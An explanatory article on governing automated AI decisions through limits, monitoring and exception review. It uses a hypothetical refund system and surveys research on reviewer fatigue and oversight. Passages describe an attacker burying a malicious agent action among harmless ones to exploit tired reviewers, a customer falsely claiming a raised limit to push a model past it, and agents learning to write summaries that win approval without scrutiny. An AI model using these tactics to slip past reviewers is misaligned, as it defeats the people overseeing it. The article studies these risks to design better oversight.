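# Governing AI decisions by limits and monitoring instead of reviewing each one

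## What does it mean to govern the decision logic instead of each decision?

Organisations use AI systems to make large numbers of similar decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, block a suspicious payment or refund a customer. A person can review and approve each decision before it takes effect. Alternatively, people can govern the decision logic, which is the combination of rules, models, thresholds and objectives that turns the facts of a case into a decision. They approve that logic in advance, set limits on what it may do, monitor the results, and individually review only the cases that stand out.

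A hypothetical retailer uses an AI system to decide 10,000 refund requests a day. On an ordinary day, the system grants 30% of them at an average of $40, for a total of 3,000 refunds and $120,000. It may pay at most $200 per refund and $150,000 a day. The daily limit is a cumulative cap, meaning that it applies to the total of many decisions. If a fault made the system grant every request at the maximum, the $200 limit alone would allow a loss of $2 million in a day, but the cumulative cap would stop payments at $150,000, after 750 refunds.

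### The four parts of the approach

Governing the decision logic begins with approving it. At the retailer, the head of customer service might decide which grounds justify a refund, check how the system would have decided a batch of past requests, and sign off the version that goes live. After that, nobody applies the refund policy to routine requests by hand. Approval is harder when the system has learned from data, because much of its logic was not written by a person. Gradient Institute's *De-Risking Automated Decisions* explains that people specify the objective and the data, and the system generates its decisions from those. An approver who cannot read the logic line by line has to judge it partly by its results on test cases.

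People then set the limits. Someone at the retailer has to decide that a single refund should never exceed $200 and a day's refunds should never exceed $150,000, and software enforces both limits. Staff no longer check amounts or decide how much money to risk on each refund, because choosing the limits settled that for every request.

Monitoring can catch problems that the limits don't stop. Suppose the share of requests granted gradually rises from 30% to 36%. The retailer now spends $144,000 a day, $24,000 more than before, but neither limit has stopped a payment. A person who compares the grant rate, average payment and daily total with their usual values can notice the change and look for its cause. However, that person sees only figures about the decisions and does not read the individual decisions.

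A person still handles the exceptions in full, such as a request for $240 back for a coat or a receipt that matches no order in the database. The system passes, or escalates, these requests to a clerk, who reads the correspondence and decides. Because the clerk no longer handles ordinary requests, they may gradually lose their sense of what one looks like.

Some companies say they already divide the work in roughly this way. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), a briefing from MIT CISR, a business research centre, draws on some thirty interviews with executives at nine companies. It sorts decisions by how ambiguous they are and how serious an error would be. For routine decisions, the company fixes the framing in advance and automates the rest while a human process owner watches for patterns. Where the decision is well defined but errors would be serious, people set the tolerance for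 risk, handle the exceptions, and give a named owner the authority to change the system. The briefing's main example is One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents (systems that take actions over many steps) in operation in early 2026. Its agents resolve over 60% of the questions customers ask through its app, under a rule its leaders treat as non-negotiable, that the company must never get a customer's price wrong.

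The briefing relies on executives' descriptions of their own arrangements. It gives no error rates and no comparison with per-decision review, so it is evidence that companies use the approach, but not that it works. Its two categories also fit the refund case poorly, because a single mistaken $40 refund is routine but the same mistake in 3,000 refunds a day is not.

### Decisions, limits and anomalies

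In the refund case, a decision is whether the retailer pays a particular request, and how much. The decision logic includes more than the AI model. SAS (2026), a software company that sells tools for governing decision logic, lists business rules, analytical and AI models, optimisation logic, external data and policy constraints among the components of an automated decision. If the model scores each request for credibility and the retailer lowers the score needed for a refund, hundreds of decisions a day may change even though the model hasn't. Someone who approved only the model would miss this change.

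A limit is a stated boundary on a decision or on a total, and a decision can stay within it and still be wrong. The system might pay $60 to a customer who never bought the item, well under the $200 maximum. It might also refuse a customer whose $35 blender arrived broken. Because a refusal involves no payment, none of the 7,000 refusals on an ordinary day can breach a limit on payments. The two limits therefore protect the retailer's money but not customers who are wrongly refused.

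An anomaly is a decision or pattern that is unusual compared with a chosen baseline, but it isn't necessarily an error. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle and 900 additional customers ask for $60 each on the same afternoon. The system correctly grants every request. The grant rate jumps, the average payment rises, and the day's total is on course to reach $174,000, which is $24,000 above the cap. Monitoring would flag the afternoon as highly unusual, and the cap would block the last few hundred refunds, even though the customers are owed them. Compared with the days after earlier recalls, the same afternoon might look entirely normal.

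So a limit can let a wrong decision through or stop a right one. A person examines exceptions to sort out some of these cases, but can do so only for the cases that reach them, and the refused blender would not be one of them.

### In the loop, on the loop and over the loop

Writers on AI usually describe such arrangements by where a person stands relative to a "loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to several fields. The human's role was to prevent unintended harm in aviation, to authorise consequential actions in the debate on autonomous weapons, and to supply feedback for further training in machine learning. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) define this phrase and two later ones. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and intervenes on exceptions,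 and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

| Position | In the refund case | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A clerk releases every refund | No refund goes out |
| On the loop | A supervisor watches payments live and can hold one | The refund goes out |
| Over the loop | A manager sets the $200 and $150,000 limits and reads the daily figures | Refunds continue under the existing limits |

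In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose replacing the spatial metaphor with a test close to asking what happens when the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if no decision comes out without their contribution, and on the loop if the system produces decisions by default and the person can redirect it. By this test, a clerk whose mandatory click releases each refund is in the loop even if the clerk never reads the request. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adds that a required step provides no oversight if people complete it as a matter of routine.

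Baum and Laux divide the corrective role by time rather than giving "over the loop" its own category. A supervisor at a live screen is synchronous and can still stop the payment being processed, while a manager who reads yesterday's figures is asynchronous and can change only how the system behaves from now on. Their third mode, anticipatory, covers people who set constraints and boundaries before the system operates. Their example is a self-driving car, where emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene, but a person can adjust the trigger distance beforehand.

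Governing the decision logic belongs mainly with the anticipatory mode, more commonly called "over the loop", because people approve the logic and set the limits before any particular refund. Monitoring is asynchronous if somebody reads a daily report and synchronous if somebody watches a screen. When an escalated request waits for a clerk, that clerk is in the loop for that request. The approach therefore mixes these positions, and Darapaneni and colleagues recommend mixing them according to what is at stake. They also warn that people who approve everything start to rubber-stamp, people who monitor lose vigilance, and people who review aggregates discover harm to an individual late.

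In the anticipatory mode, Baum and Laux count advance limits as human involvement in a running system only if people can inspect what the system does and revise the limits accordingly. Otherwise, the limits are just part of the system's design. Even people who are placed to do this need the information, ability and authority to do it.

Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to human on the loop. One interviewee from the energy industry wanted people in the loop at the start, with their involvement gradually reduced as confidence in the system grew. In a defence case, national law ruled out the move for lethal decisions, however capable the technology. The interviews show what practitioners expect, not whether the move is safe. In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana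 and colleagues argue that careless talk of loops obscures what human involvement achieves and lets organisations present their systems in the best possible light, much as greenwashing does for environmental impact.

### Older versions of the idea

Managers faced the same problem long before computers. In *Shop Management* (1911), Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management", described the head of a large business who was swamped by letters and reports because he believed that initialing or stamping each one kept him in close touch with the business. Taylor instead recommended the "exception principle", under which the manager receives only condensed reports comparing results with past averages or standards. An assistant first goes over these reports and points out the exceptions, both the especially good and the especially bad. Unusually good results deserve attention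 in the refund system too, since a sudden fall in the grant rate saves money but may mean that the system is turning away people with valid claims. The principle also makes the manager dependent on the assistant, because an exception that the assistant overlooks never reaches the manager.

Taylor did not say how large a departure has to be before it deserves attention. Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked on that question in manufacturing. NIST's *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?* dates his first sketch of a control chart to a memorandum of 16 May 1924. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931) asked the reader to write the letter *a* repeatedly and observe that no two came out alike. A controlled process also varies, so he called a phenomenon controlled when past experience allows people to predict, at least within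 limits, how it will vary in future. He took a result outside those limits as a sign that the routine had broken down.

Shewhart derived his limits from how the process had behaved, in order to detect a change, whereas the retailer bases its $150,000 cap on how much it is prepared to lose. A system can breach either one without breaching the other.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, described what he called supervisory control, in which a person instructs a computer from time to time and watches the results while the computer runs the process. He also helped devise a well-known ten-level scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. Baum and Laux point out that the scale treats the step from level 5 to level 6 as one increment among others, although it changes the person's role from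 approving actions to stopping them. At the retailer, this step would mean that a refund nobody reviews in time goes out instead of waiting for approval.

"Decision-logic governance" is not an established term. The idea goes by several names, including management by exception, bounded autonomy and human on the loop, and SAS sells a version as "decision governance". The engineer Rahul Chandel calls his version "autonomic governance" in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, a post on the blog of *Communications of the ACM*. He had worked on a platform that sent two million messages a second across 47 markets, where each new algorithm set off weeks of legal and compliance review. He proposes building the rules into the software. A reader objected that this resembles letting corporations write and enforce their own laws. Chandel replied that people would still define the rules, that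 the system would stop and escalate when a case became complex, and that he meant the proposal for operational compliance, not criminal justice or medical coverage. The reply narrows the proposal considerably but does not fully meet the objection, which also concerned who gets to write the rules and whether anyone outside the company can check them.

### A dispute about fixed limits

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum favour continuing oversight of AI but doubt that fixed limits can provide it. They argue that lawmakers should stop thinking of AI rules as guardrails. To write a fixed rule, a regulator has to know in advance which actions and outcomes are acceptable, and they consider AI too varied and too quick to change for that. A fixed rule can also miss its target, since a model barred from using racial variables may still learn to discriminate from zip codes that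 correlate with race. And a guardrail on a road works without anyone attending to it, which they think people should not expect of AI rules. They would instead require each firm to identify its own risks, monitor them and keep its plans up to date, subject to audit. They compare this to a leash, which allows movement but which someone has to hold.

Coglianese and Crum write about the rules that regulators impose on firms, and only part of their argument applies to limits that a firm sets for its own system. They accept that AI built for a narrow, well-defined task can reasonably face a fixed test, as car brakes do. A refund system is narrow in this sense, and the retailer knows its own prices, so the objection that nobody can specify the right boundary has little force against a $200 maximum. The zip-code problem is a stronger objection, because a rule that forbids the system to consider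 a customer's ethnicity would not by itself prevent unequal refusals. Coglianese and Crum also expect firms on a leash to install their own guardrails, so the real disagreement is about how much fixed limits can achieve without continuing attention.

Governing by limits and monitoring can also fail. Coglianese and Crum cite studies in which rules of this type reduced toxic air pollution and foodborne illness, but they warn that firms can also produce the required plans without making a serious effort to carry them out. In one of their examples, a self-driving car in Arizona in 2018 detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her. The human driver, who was supposed to monitor the system and take over if it failed, was allegedly watching television on her phone.

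## What happens when a person must review every decision?

Suppose the retailer requires a clerk to approve each of its 10,000 refund decisions a day, including refusals. At two minutes each, the work takes about 333 hours, or a full eight-hour day for about 42 clerks working without breaks. With only ten clerks, each request gets less than 29 seconds.

Hiring all 42 clerks would still not ensure that they catch the system's mistakes. Each clerk would read about 238 requests a day. If the system gets 1% of them wrong, the clerk should object to two or three and accept its decisions on the rest.

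### Why reviewers miss bad decisions

A clerk who sees the system's verdict before reading the request may accept it without enough checking, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

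The researchers simulated the AI product, and a tool in real use would probably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. A more accurate tool would give readers fewer wrong suggestions, but they might also trust it more.

Rarity also makes people miss things, even when no machine advises them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in one artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate (the share of targets people fail to catch). Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a working clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not into a hospital's normal screening work. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a setting where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage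 of the cancers during normal screening, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the study for a miss rate as high as 30%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. When targets became rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, and this criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there". Their sensitivity, or ability to tell a target from everything else, changed by only 0.13, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. Professionals were no less affected than novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the most extreme results. It may also be smaller at work, because shifts were larger in experiments that told people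 after every trial whether they were right, and few reviewers at work get such feedback.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and instead attribute most misses of rare targets to attention drifting from the task (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

Reading refund requests differs from searching an image, so these miss rates do not apply directly. Caruso and colleagues describe other experiments in which people sorted ambiguous items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people broadened it to include more items. A clerk who behaved this way would start objecting to correct decisions, which is a different failure from approving bad ones.

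Time pressure is another likely cause, but the experimental evidence for it is weaker. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that time pressure and information overload led them to stop attending to computer warnings. But when Caruso and colleagues compared searches with no time limit, limits of 8 to 12 seconds and limits under 6 seconds, tighter limits did not reliably worsen the effect of rarity. This may be because tasks with short deadlines often used simpler images. We can't conclude from this result that 29 seconds is enough for a clerk to judge a disputed refund.

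Repetition can wear reviewers down even when they have enough time. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish between overload, caused by the amount and complexity of the work, and desensitisation, caused by seeing the same alert repeatedly. Hiring more reviewers reduces the overload, but each of them still sees similar requests all day.

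### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most direct figures on how repeated approvals affect people who supervise an AI agent. Claude Code is an agent that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. It used to ask the developer to approve individual actions by default. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced this default on most of its individual and team plans with an automated check, which blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

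Before the change, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous actually ran. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals also show how often the two agreed:

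| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and had an interest in showing that its new default was safe. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command could not damage anything they cared about. A session with one planted command also differs from ordinary work, where danger is often less obvious and depends on what the developer is trying to do. The company does not say whether the vendor placed the command at random, so some of the fall from 17% to 5% could reflect differences between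 testers or tasks. It also gives no false-alarm rate (the share of good decisions that a check blocks) for either the testers or the check, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100% on this test. The 89% therefore does not measure the check's error rate on real traffic.

Even with these reservations, the gap between 143 and 937 is too large to dismiss. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a plain approve-or-reject prompt, repeated dozens of times, provides much protection, though it doesn't show how well people would do with a better prompt.

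Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a perfectly attentive user might also approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they apply their judgment more to what the agent is trying to do than to individual commands. At the retailer, the same staff might contribute more by debating the grounds for a refund than by approving refunds one at a time.

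A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% figure does not measure how many dangers people caught. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also reports that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. If the agent then departs from the plan, approving the plan offers no protection unless someone or something also checks the agent's actions.

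Many users had already removed much of the review themselves. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed.

### Can sending people fewer cases be safer?

If reviewers get worse as they review more, then each unnecessary request may reduce their chance of catching the next serious one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a model of this. It uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Automated rules and an AI model score each action for risk, and any action that scores above a threshold goes to a person. Turan assumes that the person's reliability then falls with the load:

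r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of reviews so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. Beyond that capacity, r drops with each review by s, which Turan sets at 0.02, until it reaches a floor, r_min, of 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

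For this reviewer, the safest policy in the simulation sends 64% of actions for review and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action lets 57% of the dangerous ones through, because nearly half of all actions reach the reviewer after their reliability has fallen to its minimum. Sending too few is also dangerous, because the automated scorer then approves more of the dangerous actions by itself.

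An attacker can exploit the same mechanism. In another simulation, Turan hides one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. If the system sends 88% of routine actions for review, the tired reviewer approves the malicious one 40% of the time. If it sends only 26%, the attack fails with 50 harmless actions but succeeds with a large enough number.

These results follow from an assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. The curve does not include recovery, so it cannot show any benefit from a break or a second reviewer. No human reviewers took part. Three AI-simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk labelled the actions, but only to measure disagreement over what counts as risky. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

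The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If real reviewers performed like those testers, they would miss most dangerous cases even with fewer to review. The model shows that more review can make a system less safe, but the retailer can't use it to decide what share of requests to send to its clerks.

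### When review makes a weak system look safe

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents and concluded that the policies give people oversight tasks that most evidence suggests they do badly. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often made the opposite mistake and overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more people being detained. Green also notes some evidence against his view from an evaluation in Allegheny County, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

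His more distinctive argument is that requiring review can do harm beyond the errors reviewers miss. The requirement reassures officials and the public, so an agency can adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have to fix or abandon. When the algorithm then causes harm, the blame falls on a frontline worker who had little say in its design. At the retailer, a manager might accept a poor refund model because "a clerk checks everything", then blame the clerk when a bad decision goes out.

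Green discusses *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score if it may only accompany decisions that judges would have reached anyway. To improve decisions, a score has to influence them, and then its flaws matter. He thinks an agency that expects staff to override an algorithm often should improve it or stop using it.

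Green wants agencies to justify each high-stakes use of an algorithm in writing, provide evidence that any proposed human review works, and obtain public approval before they start using it. He does not conclude that algorithms should decide alone. His proposal resembles governing the decision logic because the main control comes before any individual case. But it requires much more than the retailer's internal sign-off, since people outside the organisation can refuse approval.

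*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) makes a related criticism of lawmakers who respond to a machine's weaknesses by adding a person to the process. Crootof, Kaminski and Price call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after "men are better at, machines are better at", and argue that the law should regulate the person and machine as one system. They also point out that people may be included for reasons other than catching errors, such as respecting the dignity of the person affected or making someone accountable. A clerk who catches few errors may still serve those purposes, and some laws require a person for certain decisions regardless of error rates.

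The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the authority that checks how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve assumptions that often turn out to be false, with a case for each:

| Assumption | Case in which it failed |
|---|---|
| The system will operate in the conditions it was designed for | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
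| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgment | Radiologists became less accurate when AI suggestions were wrong |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham frequently followed a score for the risk of reoffending |
| The person has the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to alter how the UK exams regulator used its 2020 grading algorithm |
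| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic system that pushed the nose down |
| The person has the means to override | Polish employment advisers were overworked, and some managers forbade overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose treatments less accurately when wrong advice came with simple explanations |
| Oversight makes up for a system's defects | Many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge IBM Watson's cancer advice |
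| The person knows what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked training to interpret a violence risk score |
| The person is able to do it | The safety driver in the 2018 Arizona crash was reportedly watching television |
| The person has the right intentions | Targets for Australian welfare staff rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy |

These cases show that each assumption can fail, but not how often. On reviewers' intentions, the EDPS also cites a larger study by the EU's Joint Research Centre, which ran field experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A clerk who knows that the retailer wants to pay fewer refunds may therefore let wrongful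 refusals stand, even with plenty of time to read them.

The first two assumptions also cause problems for limits and monitoring, which rely on the system to detect unusual cases and pass them to a person. The EDPS warns that systems often cannot detect when a case is beyond their capabilities.

### The case for supporting reviewers better

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi accept most of this evidence but draw a different conclusion. They argue that review fails because developers build systems around the agent and leave the human to keep up. A coding agent produces long plans, tool calls and explanations, then interrupts its user for approval on its own schedule. Each time, the user has to work out what is going on. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the user gradually loses practice at the underlying work and becomes worse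 at judging the agent.

The proposed remedy changes both the software and the reviewer's job. Reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the agent's, so that the agent's suggestion influences them less. The agent could present each logical unit of work as a batch, so that the reviewer sees how its actions fit together. Software could check whatever needs no judgment. Managers could enforce breaks, rotate staff, have reviewers regularly do the task without AI, and drop targets that reward speed. They could also plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a rest or retraining. Several of these measures, including breaks, rotation and planted errors, do not depend on reviewers noticing that they are tired.

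Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that agents demand more of people, because a search engine returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for authorisation to act while a plan is already under way. They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but add that these rely on the same attention that wears out. They also warn that if developers train agents on user approvals, careless approvals may teach the agents to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

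The argument exposes a gap in the case against review. Anthropic's testers used ordinary permission prompts, and the study did not test these forms of support. Their 13.6% is evidence against that way of reviewing, but it doesn't show what well-supported reviewers could achieve. Little other research settles the matter. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on oversight is either controlled studies of artificial tasks or conceptual argument.

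Research on rare targets has tested a few similar remedies, with mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test cases did no better than having two people screen each image. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that offering a higher reward for finding rare targets improved their detection. These studies all used visual searches, and none tested the whole set of supports that Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

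An organisation can at least test whether its reviewers are effective. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for review in which the reviewer cannot in practice exercise independent judgment. It recommends testing whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from their employer, and whether their interventions change outcomes. The retailer could plant wrong refusals among the day's requests and count how many its clerks reverse.

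Better support also takes time. If recording an independent decision adds one minute to each refund request, the daily work rises from 333 hours to 500, which would take about 63 clerks. Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as scarce, and their list includes setting out what an agent may do without approval so that people can concentrate on cases that need judgment. Their position therefore fits careful review of fewer decisions better than review of all 10,000.

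### Amazon's two positions

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, has argued against making people approve agents' actions one after another. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* relays his interview with The Register, in which he says that people asked for repeated approvals soon go from doing a good job to doing a poor one. He compares the reviewer to a nurse who answers every alarm on the first day, then hears weeks of false ones and eventually misses a real emergency.

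Brandwine prefers "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, logs record on whose behalf it acted, and the person who deployed it remains responsible for what it does. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, and each agent has a maximum set of permissions. These measures establish who is responsible for a failure and may prevent some failures, though The Next Web notes that none of them is foolproof. Brandwine offers an analogy and his own experience but no measurements, and Amazon has a commercial interest in agents that work without constant approval.

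Amazon has also responded to failures by adding review. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week in March 2026, one of which blocked checkout and account access for six hours. Internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" linked to changes made with generative AI. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had acted on bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company then added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes.

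The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Brandwine objects to a stream of small approvals, while the new rule requires an experienced engineer to review proposed changes to software that millions of customers use. Such changes are presumably far fewer than the individual actions agents take, and each gives the reviewer more to judge. However, Wharton does not report whether the extra reviews prevented further outages. If engineers come to rely on AI for most of their changes, senior reviewers could face the same volume and repetition that Brandwine describes.

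Anthropic makes a similar exception for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. It advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when making these changes, even though its testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

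## How are acceptable ranges chosen and enforced?

Both of the retailer's limits concern amounts of money. An organisation can also limit which cases its system handles, what the system may do in them, and how much results may differ between groups of people.

| What the limit constrains | Example for refunds |
|---|---|
| A single decision | No refund above $200 |
| A total or rate over time | No more than $150,000 a day |
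| The kinds of case | Only orders from the past year, and no claims that a product injured someone |
| The permitted actions | The system may return money to the original card but may not change card details |
| Results across groups | No region's grant rate may fall more than five percentage points below the overall rate |

Software can check the first four before a payment goes out. The last limits a region's grant rate, which the retailer can calculate only after many decisions, when customers already have their answers. A breach gives the retailer a reason to investigate but doesn't show which refusals were wrong. The retailer also has to know which group each customer belongs to. It has their addresses but probably doesn't record their ethnicity.

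Most organisations will need several of these types of limit. For example, a customer burned by a $35 kettle may ask for only $35 back, which is well within both money limits, but the retailer will want a person to read the complaint. To ensure that happens, the retailer also needs a limit on the kinds of case the AI can decide.

### What the daily cap does when the system fails

Suppose requests arrive evenly, at about 417 an hour, and a fault at midnight makes the system pay $200 on every one. The time until payments reach the cap is:

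$150,000 ÷ (417 × $200 per hour) ≈ 1.8 hours

Payments stop at about 1:48 a.m., even if no one is awake to notice. The cap saves the retailer $1.85 million over the whole day.

The cap doesn't recover the first $150,000. If about 225 of the 750 customers paid by then had valid claims averaging $40, roughly $141,000 of that was paid in error. The cap then blocks valid refunds along with invalid ones. Over the remaining 22 hours, about 2,775 customers with valid claims get nothing unless somebody repairs the fault and reopens payments.

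The loss also depends on when the fault begins. By 11 p.m. on an ordinary day, the retailer has already paid $115,000, so the fault uses up the remaining $35,000 in about 25 minutes. But if the total resets at midnight, another $150,000 can go out by 1:48 a.m. Counting payments over the previous 24 hours instead of the calendar day prevents this. Keeping payments closed after a breach until a person reopens them is safer still, since an unrepaired fault could otherwise cost $150,000 every day.

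Some faults never push refunds up to the cap. A fault that adds $29,000 a day in wrongful refunds would bring an ordinary day's total to $149,000 and cost the retailer more than $10 million over a year. If a fault causes every request to be refused, the total falls to zero and 3,000 customers a day don't get money the retailer owes them. To catch that, the retailer also needs a lower limit, such as an alarm when it pays out less than $80,000 in a day.

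### Where the numbers come from

One starting point is the loss an organisation is prepared to bear. It is tempting to read the retailer's risk from the gap between its cap and its ordinary spending, which is $30,000, but the midnight fault cost about $141,000. Suppose the retailer can bear only $50,000 in wrongful payments. No daily cap can guarantee this without blocking refunds on ordinary days, which already cost $120,000. An hourly cap can:

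largest loss = hourly cap × hours until someone stops the fault

If the hourly cap is $10,000 and staff always step in within five hours, the loss is at most $50,000. The midnight fault would reach the hourly cap after 50 refunds, in about seven minutes.

The cap also has to leave room for busy hours, and the retailer can estimate how much from past decisions. If the 900 extra requests after the kettle recall arrived over four hours, valid refunds would total about $18,500 an hour, and the $10,000 cap would block nearly half of that amount. The retailer would have to accept that, raise the cap, or find a way to stop faults sooner.

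Averages from past data can hide unusually expensive days, such as those caused by a product recall. Suppose a retailer's daily claim payments over the past year averaged $120,000, with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of $10,000. If the totals followed a bell curve, ordinary variation would breach a $150,000 cap about once in two years, and the chance of a $174,000 day would be less than one in a million. But recalls don't follow the curve, so the retailer should also test any proposed cap against its actual busiest days. Past data can reflect old mistakes too. If an earlier system wrongly refused most furniture claims, a cap based on its payments will be too low.

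Limits on group results are especially hard to set when a group has few cases. If a region sends 100 requests a week and its true grant rate is the usual 30%, its observed rate will fall more than five points below that by chance in about one week in nine. With 1,000 requests a week, this would almost never happen.

The law can set a limit directly. If it gives customers 14 days to return an online order for any reason, the retailer may allow 30 days but not 10, whatever its past data show. This limit restricts refusals rather than payments.

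Tests help set a limit where no law or budget supplies one. The retailer could take 2,000 past requests that experienced clerks have decided carefully and run the system on them at several settings. Lowering the credibility score needed for a refund might prevent 30 wrongful refusals and add 45 wrongful payments. At $40 per payment, the retailer would pay $60 in wrongful refunds for each wrongful refusal it prevented. A person still has to decide whether that is worth paying.

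### Why the check belongs outside the model

The simplest way to set a limit is to write "never refund more than $200" in the AI model's instructions. A guide from Xebia, a technology consultancy, says that a model stays within such ranges "most of the time". At 10,000 requests a day, a model that broke the limit once in every thousand requests would still break it ten times a day. A customer could also falsely claim that a manager has raised the limit, and the model might exceed it as a result.

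Separate software can avoid both problems. The model proposes a refund, and the software compares the amount with the limit before any money moves. It never reads the customer's story, so the story can't influence it. In plain notation, the retailer's rule might look like this:

```
ALLOW refund WHEN
    amount > 0 AND amount <= 200
    AND order_number matches an order in the database
    AND refunds_in_last_24_hours + amount <= 150000
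OTHERWISE
    hold for a clerk
```

The rule that enforces a limit may not match the limit's written description. *Understanding Cedar policies*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a refund tool with a limit of "$500 or less". The rule printed beneath it requires an amount under 500, so the software would block a refund of exactly $500. Testing refunds of $499, $500 and $501 would reveal the mismatch.

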